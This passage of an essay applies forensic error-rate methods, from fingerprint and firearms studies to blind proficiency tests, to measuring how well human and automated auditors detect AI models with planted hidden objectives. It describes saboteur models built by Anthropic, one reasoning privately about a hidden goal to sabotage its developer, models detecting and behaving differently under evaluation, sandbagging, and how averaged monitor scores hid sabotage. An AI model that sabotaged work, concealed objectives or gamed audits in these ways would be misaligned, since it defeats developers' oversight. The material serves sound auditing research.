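The next table adds the false negatives and the 2011 fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues. The fingerprint figures come from Luby and Kadane, except for the half-credit rates. Luby and Kadane give those as 14% and 37%, which fit the data only if the calculation includes latent prints that examiners rejected as unusable. Their other columns exclude those prints. The half-credit rate is always midway between the "correct" and "wrong" rates, so the figures consistent with those columns are about 10% and 31%.

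| Inconclusives are | Fingerprints, false positives | Cartridge cases, false positives | Fingerprints, false negatives | Cartridge cases, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.2% | 1.9% | 14% | 2.3% |
| Correct | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Given half credit | 10% | 26% | 31% | 14% |
| Wrong | 21% | 51.5% | 55% | 26% |

Both research teams took their headline rates from the second row, which has the lowest figure in every column. PCAST preferred to leave out inconclusive answers, which roughly doubles three of the four rates but keeps the false positive rates below 2%.

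Leaving out inconclusive answers can also make the error rate meaningless. Some firearms laboratories do not let examiners eliminate a gun on the basis of fine marks alone, and Monson and colleagues allowed participants to follow such a policy. Luby and Kadane looked separately at the examiners who never made such an elimination. Their false positive rate on non-matching bullets was 0.4% when inconclusives were counted as correct and 100% when they were left out, because the only definite answers these examiners gave on those bullets were false identifications.

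### Reporting both extremes

Medical researchers face the same problem when a diagnostic test returns an unclear result. According to Cuellar and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration said in 2007 guidance that discarding such results is inappropriate. The agency recommends calculating the error rates twice, once counting every unclear result as positive and once counting every one as negative. Cuellar and colleagues want firearms researchers to do the same and treat the two values for each rate as its lower and upper bounds.

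For the Ames cartridge cases, counting every inconclusive answer as an identification gives a false positive rate of 51.5% and a false negative rate of 1.8%. Counting every one as an elimination gives a false positive rate of 0.92% and a false negative rate of 25.6%. A witness who quotes 0.92% and 1.8% together combines the lower rate from each calculation. Both rates could be right only if every inconclusive answer would have become a correct one.

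The upper bound of 51.5% is just as extreme in the other direction, since it assumes that examiners who answered inconclusive would have been wrong every time if forced to decide. The Ames data give some idea of what would have happened, because examiners had to choose between three kinds of inconclusive. On the non-matching cartridge cases, 620 of the inconclusive answers leaned towards elimination, 177 leaned towards identification and 637 leaned neither way. If examiners had followed their leanings and the neutral answers had split evenly, the false positive rate would have been about 18%, which is only a rough illustration but is far from both bounds.

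A tester can avoid this guesswork by also requiring a definite answer. Luby and Kadane cite a 2020 study in which Mattijssen and colleagues made firearms examiners choose between same source and different source, then asked whether they would have reported that item as inconclusive in casework. The tester can then count how many inconclusive answers would have been wrong and how many would have been right. Alignment auditors could answer the same two questions with almost no extra work.

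### Whether an inconclusive answer can be an error

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision can be incorrect. If a print contains enough detail to settle the question, an examiner who calls it inconclusive has made a mistake. It is hard to decide which prints contain enough detail. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight contributions to this dispute. According to the review, Dror and Scurich would leave that decision to a panel of independent experts or to the consensus of a study's participants. The statisticians Dorfman and Valliant, whose 2022 article is also in the review, want the decision based on an objective measurement, and say researchers must treat inconclusives as potential errors until somebody develops one.

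Consensus is a poor substitute for a known answer. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints with 226 examiners. In 45 instances, an examiner declared an identification where the consensus was exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them, so scoring against it would have counted 36 correct identifications as errors.

Arkes and Koehler, whose 2021 article Swofford and colleagues also summarise, argue that an inconclusive answer means that the evidence is insufficient. It is not a claim about whether two prints match, so an error rate should not count it as either correct or incorrect. Monson and colleagues take a similar view and add that the option protects suspects, because an unsure examiner does not have to guess. However, their published rates in effect count inconclusives as correct.

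Luby and Kadane try to separate the inconclusives that come from the participants from those that come from the choice of items. They imagine two studies in which a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In one, two of the eight participants answer inconclusive to everything and the rest never do, so the participants are responsible. In the other, every participant answers inconclusive on the same one of the four items and on nothing else, so the people who chose the items are responsible. Real data fall in between, so Luby and Kadane use a statistical model to estimate the examiners' share of the inconclusives, and add only that share to the errors to get what they call a failure rate. For non-matching fingerprints it is about 4%, compared with a published error rate of 0.1%. For non-matching bullets, it is about 51% among examiners who were willing to rule out a match based on fine marks.

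In *'Inconclusives'*, a 2026 reply to Luby and Kadane, Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns but doubts the conclusion. He argues that "inconclusive" is something an examiner reports, not a property of a bullet. If no single inconclusive answer can be an error, it is hard to see how a fixed proportion of them could be errors across the whole study.

Arkes, Koehler and Biedermann have the better argument about the meaning of the word "error", because an examiner who declines to answer has not said anything false. But people who use an error rate usually want to know how far they can rely on the method, so they also need to know how often it gives no answer. Swofford and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary method that returns "inconclusive" for every comparison. The method is useless, but its false positive and false negative rates are both 0%, the same as those of a perfect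 method.

Luby and Kadane's method has a weakness when applied to alignment audits. If every audit team returned an inconclusive answer on the same planted model, the method would attribute those answers to the model and leave the teams' failure rate almost unchanged. This is fair to the teams, but a developer with a similar model would still learn nothing from hiring any of them.

Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of six counts, which is the best available solution. Readers can calculate all four rates from the table, but can't reconstruct it from only two rates. They can also use it to work out what an inconclusive answer is worth as evidence. In the Ames study, examiners were inconclusive on 51% of the non-matching cartridge cases and 24% of the matching ones, so the answer was about twice as likely when a different gun had fired the cartridge. Inconclusives that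 leaned towards elimination were about 14 times as likely on non-matching sets (21.9% against 1.55%). A defendant would want the jury to hear this, particularly since prosecutors may present an inconclusive result as evidence of guilt, as Luby and Kadane note.

### What an examiner gains by avoiding hard items

Cuellar and colleagues warn that examiners may have an incentive to avoid the hardest comparisons when inconclusives count as correct or are left out of the calculation. Auditors would have the same incentive. Suppose two auditors each examine 20 clean models, five of which have odd behaviors that are hard to interpret. Auditor A reaches a verdict on all 20 and wrongly flags two. Auditor B clears the 15 easy models and calls the other five inconclusive.

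| Inconclusives are | Auditor A's false alarm rate | Auditor B's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10% | 0% |
| Correct | 10% | 0% |
| Given half credit | 10% | 12.5% |
| Wrong | 10% | 25% |

The first two rules give Auditor B an error rate of zero, even though it has not shown that it can judge a hard model. They also make it look better than Auditor A, which judged at least three of the five hard models correctly.

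Counting inconclusives as wrong, by contrast, encourages guessing. Say an auditor gets one penalty point for a wrong verdict, none for a right one and *k* for an inconclusive. If its best guess has a probability *q* of being wrong, it should decline to answer whenever *q* is greater than *k*. Counting inconclusives as correct sets *k* at 0, so declining is never worse than answering. Counting them as wrong sets *k* at 1, so the auditor should always guess. Half credit sets *k* at 0.5, which also gives the auditor no reason to decline, because the likelier of two answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

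A tester who wants auditors to give a definite verdict only when they are at least 90% sure should therefore set *k* at 0.1 and tell them so. If the tester says nothing, each auditor will choose their own standard. This evidently happened with the bullets in the Ames study, where some examiners never answered "inconclusive" and others did so on more than 90% of their sets.

### Fixing the threshold before the audit

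When auditors answer with a probability, as in the 2026 saboteur experiment, their hit rate and false alarm rate depend on the threshold for flagging a model. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that overstates the auditor's accuracy, especially when only a few models were tested.

The threshold for flagging a model should depend on what the developer would do with the answer. If a miss causes a loss of *M* and a false alarm causes a loss of *F*, flagging the model has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a hidden objective exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). The threshold is therefore 10% for a developer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% for one who considers them equally bad. The tester should write the threshold down before the auditors see any model, and should publish the individual probabilities so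 that readers who weigh the errors differently can apply their own.

Auditors also need to know how common planted models are in the test. Suppose an auditor believes that half the models are planted and gives one model a 60% probability of being planted. The evidence has raised the odds from 1 to 1.5, so it is weak. In a population of real models where 5% have a hidden objective, the same evidence would justify a probability of about 7%. The tester can tell auditors that each model had a 50% chance of being planted, independently of the others, without revealing how many planted models there are.

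### Scoring the probabilities themselves

A threshold discards information, since an auditor who says 51% and one who says 99% get the same score. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, uses the whole probability. If *p* is the auditor's stated probability that a model is planted, and *o* is 1 if it is planted and 0 if it is clean, the penalty for that model is (*p* − *o*)². The Brier score is the average penalty. A perfect score is 0, and an auditor who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

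In this invented example, two auditors examine the same four models.

| Model | Auditor C says | Penalty | Auditor D says | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Planted | 60% | 0.16 | 98% | 0.0004 |
| Clean | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Clean | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.135** | | **0.226** |

With a threshold of 50%, both auditors have two hits, one false alarm and one correct clearance. Auditor D was closer to the truth on three of the four models but was almost certain about its false alarm, and that one answer makes D barely better than someone who always says 50%. A developer would have good reason to prefer C, because a developer who sees C's 60% can at least tell that the finding needs checking.

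Auditors cannot expect to improve their Brier score by misreporting what they believe. If an auditor believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so overstating and understating confidence both make the expected score worse. Auditors can still avoid judging a hard model by answering 50%, but they receive a penalty of 0.25 when they do.

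The Brier score also depends on the mixture of models. If only 10% of them are planted, an auditor who does no work and answers 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks better than Auditor C's 0.135. Testers should therefore print this do-nothing score beside the auditor's. Because the Brier score weights misses and false alarms equally, they should also still report the hit rate and false alarm rate.

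### Some red flags, needs follow-up

An audit report that lists several worrying transcripts and recommends further work is the closest equivalent to an inconclusive fingerprint comparison. Such a report is often sensible, but in a test, an auditor who writes one about every model can later claim to have suspected every model with a planted problem without accusing any clean model.

Suppose a team examines ten planted and ten clean models, with these results:

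| | Flag | Needs follow-up | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted models** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Clean models** | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If "needs follow-up" counts as clearing the model, the hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%. If it counts as a flag, the rates are 90% and 50%. The tester should publish both pairs and keep each pair together. A team that advertised a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate would be combining two different rules. The team answered "needs follow-up" for 40% of clean models and 30% of planted ones, so that answer provides no reason to suspect a model.

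One pair will usually be more relevant. If the developer would hold back a model until someone has investigated the concerns, "needs follow-up" works as a flag, and the four clean models in the middle column are false alarms, each of which would delay a release. If the developer would release the model anyway, the three planted models in that column are misses. Before the test begins, the tester should ask the developer which it would do.

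Better still, the tester can let the team do the follow-up. The team gets a fixed amount of extra time, perhaps two more days per model, and must then state a final probability. The tester scores the answers from before and after the extra work separately, which also shows whether the work helped. A team that still cannot decide should record whether it ran out of time, lacked a tool or found evidence pointing both ways, because a developer can fix only the first two problems by paying for more time or tools.

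Lists of concerns need a severity scale for the same reason, and handwriting researchers have already argued over how to score one. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticised a study in which 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. The researchers reported 114 false positives, or 3.1%. Leaving out the inconclusives raises this only to 3.6%, but Kukucka also objected that the 114 included only definite judgements, so the rate did not count an examiner who wrongly said that two samples were "probably" by the same person. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners deliberately use the different levels to convey different strengths of opinion.

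Both sides have a point, and a tester of auditors can satisfy both by reporting errors separately for each level of the scale. An auditor who writes that a clean model "probably" has a hidden objective is less wrong than one who writes "certainly", but a developer might well cancel a release because of either report.

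## Test cases hidden in routine work

Every examiner in the FBI and Ames studies knew the items were tests. Monson and colleagues explain that the rules protecting human subjects in research required this in the larger Ames study. Laboratories have more freedom when they check the quality of their own work, and a few have mixed mock cases in with real ones without telling examiners which are which.

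### How people change when they know

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that hospital staff's hand hygiene compliance was 24 percentage points higher under open observation than under covert observation. Changes in behavior caused by being observed are called the Hawthorne effect. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* calls the term ambiguous and vague, and a tester can't use it to predict whether an examiner's error rate will rise or fall when the examiner knows about the test.

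Declared tests can understate a laboratory's error rate. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories received some declared test samples and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

People may also become more cautious when they know they are being tested. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), a 2022 survey found that firearms examiners called about 20% of their routine cases inconclusive, while the rate in studies has exceeded 50%. Some of that gap must come from the studies' harder items.

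But a declared test doesn't guarantee caution. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) notes that firearms examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less on the commercial proficiency tests their laboratories buy. In a 2023 test, however, about 19% of the answers on three bullets were false matches to a reference gun that had fired none of them. The examiners' professional association asked several of those who had erred what went wrong. Expectations or irrelevant information had swayed some of them, and others had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers. No standard correction can therefore turn an error rate from a declared test into one for ordinary work.

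### What to hide and from whom

| What the tester hides | From whom | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Examiners and anyone who talks to them | Hints reach the examiner |
| The share of items that match | Examiners | They adjust their answers to fit the expected total |
| Irrelevant facts of the case | Examiners | They see what they expect to see |
| The fact that it is a test | Examiners and their supervisors | They take more care, or fewer risks, than usual |
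| The true answer and the examiner's name | Whoever scores the answers | They read ambiguous answers generously |

A tester can hide some facts about a test and reveal others, but the usual terms don't make clear which are hidden. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues (2018) note that some researchers use "double blind" for tests in which neither the examiner nor the organiser knows the answers, while others use it for tests that examiners don't know they are taking. They call their own design part-declared, meaning that examiners know they may receive tests but not when.

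Irrelevant facts do the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. According to Scientific American, examiners who have reason to suspect a particular weapon may unconsciously focus on similarities and ignore conflicting marks. In an alignment audit, the model's launch date is irrelevant but could easily influence the auditor's verdict. The model's training history is harder to classify, because an auditor could legitimately use it to decide where to look.

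The tester can tell auditors in a declared test that each model has a 50% chance of being planted, but saying so in a hidden test would reveal the test. Auditors in a hidden test therefore rely on their expectation from real work, probably that nearly every model is sound, and the test measures how well they do with that expectation.

### How Houston builds a mock case

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began submitting mock cases to its own analysts in 2015. By 2018 it aimed for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework. Hundl and colleagues describe how a quality division, separate from the sections that examine evidence, invents a suspect and an offence and generates a case number in the police records system. Its staff then take the evidence to the police property room to be barcoded as usual. Several officers have agreed to let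 the division submit requests in their names. The division tells them each time, so that an officer who gets a follow-up question doesn't say the case doesn't exist.

Fingerprint test cases need prints that a database search can find, so volunteers' prints go into the local database under false names. The division invents only burglaries and other non-violent crimes because the laboratory searches prints from those cases locally, which keeps the fakes out of state and federal databases.

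Analysts completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were giving a blind second opinion. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861, or about 6%, as mock cases. They recognised 11% of the seized drug cases, three of 25 firearms cases and one of 107 fingerprint comparisons.

Small details revealed which cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their other hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that they had almost identical drug samples. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would put their hands. One firearms examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

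Analysts who spot a test get a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. This encourages them to report their suspicions, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made them hyperaware of the programme. The 6% may still be too low, since it leaves out suspicions that analysts didn't report.

The people who prepare tests make mistakes too. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample.

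### What the Houston results can show

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 fingerprints in 144 cases and reports no false matches. However, for 41% of the prints, examiners reported no association even though the right person's prints were in the database. The database search had listed the right person as a candidate for only two of those prints. A summary of the paper from CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, adds that the correct source appeared in the top ten search results only 41.7% of the time.

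Most of the misses therefore arose before an examiner had the right print to look at. The FBI's black-box studies could not have detected this, because they gave examiners ready-made pairs. Alignment audits have a similar weak point. A human auditor who reads only the transcripts an automated agent ranks highest will miss whatever the agent ranks low, however good the auditor's judgement is.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases in which 11 examiners made 570 determinations between 2015 and 2021. The laboratory found no false matches or false eliminations. But examiners answered inconclusive on 106 of 143 non-matching comparisons (74%) and 119 of 386 matching ones (31%). The laboratory had deliberately included hard items, such as bullets from Glock pistols, whose barrels mark bullets poorly.

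Those inconclusives weaken the evidence that false matches are rare, because examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 non-matching comparisons. When there are no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. That is about 8% for these 37 answers and about 1.1% for the 267 definite answers on matching comparisons. The same bullet could appear in several comparisons, so they were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

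Examiners eliminated only 13 of the 72 non-matching bullets, and in every case they relied on class characteristics, the features that a manufacturer gives to all guns of the same design. The programme therefore recorded no correct eliminations of bullets from a different gun with the same class characteristics.

The laboratory also relied partly on its own judgement to decide which results were "satisfactory". Managers of the firearms section assessed the evidence beforehand, then decided whether each inconclusive answer was technically sound. Unlike the examiners, these managers were not blind. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory did not consistently record in advance which items it expected to be inconclusive. Each result was also the agreed opinion of two examiners, and the second could normally see the first's conclusions, so the figures describe the laboratory's process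 better than any individual's skill.

### What happened when examiners recognised a test

Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, used cases where blinding failed to study how examiners' answers change when they know they are being tested. Undark reports that in their 2025 analysis, examiners who recognised a firearms test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Critics say the data cannot support firm conclusions, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. Stout warns that results from so few examiners may not apply to the roughly 900 in the country.

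The tests that examiners recognised were not a random sample, which is a further reason for caution. If harder items are easier to recognise as tests, examiners would give more inconclusive answers on recognised tests even if recognition did not affect their answers. The Dutch programme suggests this can happen.

In 2015 and 2016, the Dutch police submitted 21 mock cases to the Netherlands Forensic Institute, whose firearms examiners also completed 779 real cases in those years. The mock cases all imitated minor incidents without victims or suspects, while the real cases were more varied and some had victims. The police fired 137 cartridges from 40 pistols, 39 of them Glocks, and damaged some of the cartridge cases, for example by driving over them. The examiners drew 53 conclusions about which cartridge cases came from the same gun, and all 53 were correct. Kerkhoff and colleagues give a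 95% confidence interval of 0 to 6.8% for the error rate.

They also checked how well the blinding worked. After every case, real or mock, examiners filled in a questionnaire about whether they thought it was a test. The examiners recognised three of the 21 tests and wrongly suspected eight real cases, so three of their 11 suspicions were right.

Examiners recognised three of the tests, each time because the cartridge cases came from different guns of the same type. This is unusual in casework, but testers need such items because they give examiners a chance to make a false match. The three tests accounted for nine of the 22 correct conclusions that cartridge cases came from different guns.

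The best disguise was to make tests appear to come from Caribbean islands. Eight tests used it, some with a fake invoice, and examiners believed seven were real. Kerkhoff and colleagues accept that the trick will not work again now that they have published it. They had also announced the programme in advance and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Developers testing their own auditors would do well to follow both practices.

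### Costs and obstacles

Materials generally cost less than staff. Houston spent nothing on supplies for firearms tests in 2018, compared with $2,245 for commercial tests, though blood samples for toxicology cost nearly $29,000. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme of this size needs at least two full-time staff. The police must also let the laboratory use their names, records and unwanted guns, which a smaller laboratory might struggle to arrange.

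Even with this help, realistic test cases are still hard to make. Bullets fired into a water tank look too clean. Stout told Undark that his staff were trying to produce bullets that looked as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall.

### A planted model in the audit queue

Suppose a developer audits every candidate model before release, including intermediate snapshots, and wants to add a planted model and a clean one without the auditors knowing. The simplest way is to take two copies of a recent snapshot and train one to have a hidden objective. The developer gives the other the same amount of extra training on harmless material, since auditors might otherwise learn to flag any model with signs of extra training.

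Somebody has to keep the secret, and somebody has to be able to stop a release.

| Role | Knows it is a test | Knows whether the model is planted |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian of the test records | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers who train the test models | Yes | Yes |
| Manager who controls releases | Yes | No |
| Staff who answer the auditors' questions | No | No |
| Auditors and their supervisor | No | No |
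| Scorer | Yes | Only after recording the verdict |

The scorer sorts the report as flagged, cleared or needing follow-up before learning what the testers planted, then judges whether the auditors named it. The custodian should preferably work for an outside body, because a developer that cites its audits as reassurance has an interest in its auditors doing well.

Auditors inside a company have more ways to recognise a mock case than Houston's analysts do. They may know that nobody is planning a launch, or notice that the model is missing from the training records. Two test models built from the same snapshot will share odd turns of phrase, much as the two drug samples shared a spectrum. An auditor with access to the weights could compare them with the previous snapshot and find the kind of small, isolated change that planting leaves. Testers can reduce this risk by scheduling mock cases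 for times when real candidates also receive a short final round of training.

A planted model is most dangerous when it fools the auditors, because they will then recommend releasing it. The block on release therefore cannot depend on the audit. Before the audit starts, the custodian should store the model where nobody can deploy it, copy it or use it to train another model. The release manager holds a separate veto, and a second person keeps a sealed record in case the custodian is away. The planted behaviour should also be fairly harmless, such as favouring an invented company. Houston similarly restricts its fakes to local fingerprint searches, which keeps them out of systems that other people rely on.

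A hit also causes trouble, because auditors who find a hidden objective might halt other work or alert the board. The custodian should disclose the test as soon as the auditors have recorded their verdict, before more people are alarmed.

The reverse mistake, taking a real case for a test, is worse because the auditor may then treat an alarming finding lightly. Dutch examiners made this mistake in eight real cases. Auditors who suspect a test should record the suspicion in a sealed note, finish the audit as usual and report every finding as if it were real. Nobody should confirm or deny the suspicion until the verdict is final.

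The main limitation is that most developers would run too few hidden tests. Houston's 5% target gave its drug analysts 30 mock cases a month, but a developer that audits 20 candidate models a year would get only one a year at that rate. Hidden transcripts would take much less work to prepare than hidden models. The tester could add transcripts of known sabotage, along with innocent transcripts that look odd, to the batch that a human auditor reads. This would produce far more data, but only about the reading stage of the audit. If an outside firm does the audit, its contract would have to permit hidden tests of either kind.

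### When an investigator agent recognises the benchmark

Published benchmarks such as AuditBench describe their planted behaviours, and these descriptions can end up in the training data of later models. An investigator agent built on such a model may recognise the benchmark and work through the published list instead of investigating. Its hit rate would then be a poor guide to its performance on a model with an unfamiliar objective.

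Removing the model's name and turning off web access helps but does not erase what the agent learned in training. The tester can estimate how much that knowledge raises the agent's score by planting some unpublished behaviours with the same methods and at similar difficulty. If the agent finds 80% of the published behaviours and 50% of the unpublished ones, recognition is a likely explanation for the gap. A clean model that resembles the benchmark's models is also useful, because an agent guessing from memory will tend to report one of the published behaviours in it.

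As with the Dutch questionnaire, the tester can ask the agent after each audit whether it thought the model came from a known benchmark. The tester can also search the agent's working notes for references to one. A denial is weak evidence that the agent didn't recognize the benchmark, since it may have used the published list without mentioning it.

### When the target model recognises the audit

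The model being audited receives the same artificial prompts whether or not the auditor knows about the test, so the model may still detect the audit. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and that some models' written reasoning mentions the evaluation. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition.

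An auditor's hit rate can be misleading because most planted models pursue their objective whether or not they recognise an audit, unless the testers have trained them to do otherwise. An auditor could find all of them and still miss a model that behaves well whenever it detects an audit.

Testers can measure the effect of concealment by planting the same objective in two models. One pursues it all the time, and the other is trained to suspend it when a conversation looks like an audit. If auditors flag the first model 80% of the time and the second 30%, concealment has lowered the detection rate by 50 percentage points. However, the second model learns to recognise audits from examples the testers chose. A model that learned to recognise them by itself might use cues the testers left out, and the drop could then be larger.

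Auditors can also make their prompts more realistic by basing them on real tasks and conversations, with users' personal details removed. They can check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise an audit without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Auditors learn more by comparing the model's behaviour in the audit with its behaviour in ordinary use, although for an unreleased model the developer may have only internal use to compare with.

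## Experiments with human auditors

Researchers have published only a few experiments in which people audited language models of known status. The auditors generally knew they were being tested.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic game from earlier that year in which four teams investigated the same model, which had a hidden objective. According to the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), three teams found the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the training data.

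Later experiments added clean models.

### Five models in two hours

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents. A model with a sabotage goal could therefore damage later models. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues published a test of whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would detect such a model.

All five test models came from one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained further on internal company knowledge so that it could recognise the company's code. That version was one of the two clean models. The other had extra training on documents based on Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

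To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and plan the damage in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained the saboteurs on the remaining text. The instructions called for subtle damage in the examples used to train two of the saboteurs, and for as much damage as possible in those used to train the third. To give one of the two subtle saboteurs a motive, the researchers also trained it on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations.

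The three saboteur models did most of their damage in Anthropic's own work. On ordinary users' coding tasks, the two subtle models committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues still call all three overt because nobody had trained them to hide from an audit.

The automated agent Petri examined all five models with the same settings as in a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to try to identify them. Reading all of the roughly 2,100 transcripts would have left him at most three and a half seconds for each, so he used Petri's scores to choose which ones to open. Petri rates every transcript on several scales. The scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour was particularly useful, because many of the transcripts that scored high on it contained incriminating examples.

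Bowman classed all five models correctly, with probabilities above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the clean models. He wrote of each saboteur that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". These are very good results for two hours' work, but with only two clean models, even an auditor with a high false alarm rate could classify both correctly by chance.

He found several examples of open sabotage in each planted model, mostly in coding tasks. In one transcript from a non-coding task, an employee claims emergency authority and orders the model to release a different AI system outside the company. The model looks up the supposed authority, finds that it does not exist and refuses. The reply alone would have raised no concern, but in its reasoning the model refers to its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" and considers whether the order is a test, in which case refusing might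 earn it more freedom later.

That evidence depended on access to the model's reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a saboteur trained differently might not reveal its sabotage in its reasoning. They doubt that this access decided the outcome, because Bowman also found sabotage in the actions of all three models.

Bowman missed some evidence during the game. When the researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." Missing this did not change his verdict, but it would matter in a test that also scored how much of the available evidence an auditor finds.

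### How the summaries lost the evidence

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. Petri had identified the other two saboteurs' misconduct in individual transcripts but left it out of its overall reports, and its average scores did not separate those two from the clean models.

An average can hide this kind of evidence. In an invented example, Petri scores 2,100 transcripts for misconduct from 1 to 10, and a typical transcript scores 3. The model openly sabotages its task in 20 transcripts, which each score 9. These raise the average by 20 × 6 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.06 points. A model that never sabotages its task but behaves slightly more erratically than usual across all its transcripts could easily have a higher average.

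Treutlein and colleagues think something similar happened here. All five models misbehaved in scattered and mostly unrelated ways, so the transcripts contained plenty of minor misconduct. Bowman avoided this problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts first. A single transcript in which a model states that it intends sabotage is strong evidence, even if the other 2,099 are ordinary.

A rule that flagged any model with at least one alarming transcript would flag every model. Figures in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, show why. The company has an automated monitor that checks its staff's everyday use of Claude and judges individual outputs. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the three saboteurs, it flagged all of them, but it also flags 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, an audit of a sound model would produce about 25 flagged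 transcripts out of 2,100, and probably more, since audit prompts are designed to provoke misconduct. Somebody has to read those transcripts and decide whether any of them indicates a real problem, and in this experiment Bowman did that.

### Why the clean models looked guilty

Both clean models scored noticeably worse on Petri's scales than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues report that if the clean models had behaved as well as the released one, Petri's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. Petri's result of one out of three is therefore partly due to which models it was tested on.

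They do not explain why the clean models were worse. The most likely cause is the extra training on company knowledge, which all five test models received and the released model did not. Developers work hard on how a released model behaves, and further training for another purpose can undo some of that work.

Anthropic had the same problem in another exercise, summarised in its risk report. Researchers trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, using realistic variants of the company's own training process, and compared each with a baseline model. The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than their baselines. In a manual review with a much stricter time limit than a real audit, a human found deceptive behaviour in all four that would have triggered a major investigation in a real model. The review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in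 all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to the way it trained the baselines.

The hit rate in that exercise is four out of four. The false alarm rate could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on the cut-off for flagging a model. If auditors flag only models that deserve a major investigation, there may have been no false alarms, although Anthropic does not explicitly say that every baseline fell short of that standard. If they flag every model with concerning behaviour, all four baselines are false alarms. Anthropic also does not say whether the reviewer knew which models were the baselines. A reviewer who knew could easily have judged them more leniently.

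Badly behaved clean models make a test harder in one respect, because the auditor has to distinguish a saboteur from a model that is just erratic. They also make the test less like a real audit, where the auditor expects a fairly polished model and can treat any oddity as a warning. A tester could include a released model among the clean ones to see how auditors handle both polished and erratic clean models.

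In its most recent exercise, Anthropic audited a model trained to introduce flaws into code only in rare circumstances. The audit did not detect this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring of everyday use did. The company says its audits succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind, but it had made an extensive effort to hide the planted trait in only one of them, the four-team game of 2025.

### A team that flagged every clean model

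*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which is when a model conceals how capable it is. A sandbagging model might do badly on a test of hacking skills and so be released to the public with weaker safeguards than it needs. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, formed two equal teams of three or four people from its own staff. One team built the models and wanted the auditors to fail, and the other team audited the models.

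The auditors played a trial game, then a final game with new models. In each game they received two sandbagging models and three clean ones, with the models' results on a set of capability tests. They had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging, overall and on particular tests. A referee enforced the rules and scored how clearly the auditors' evidence supported each accusation, which few other experiments have done.

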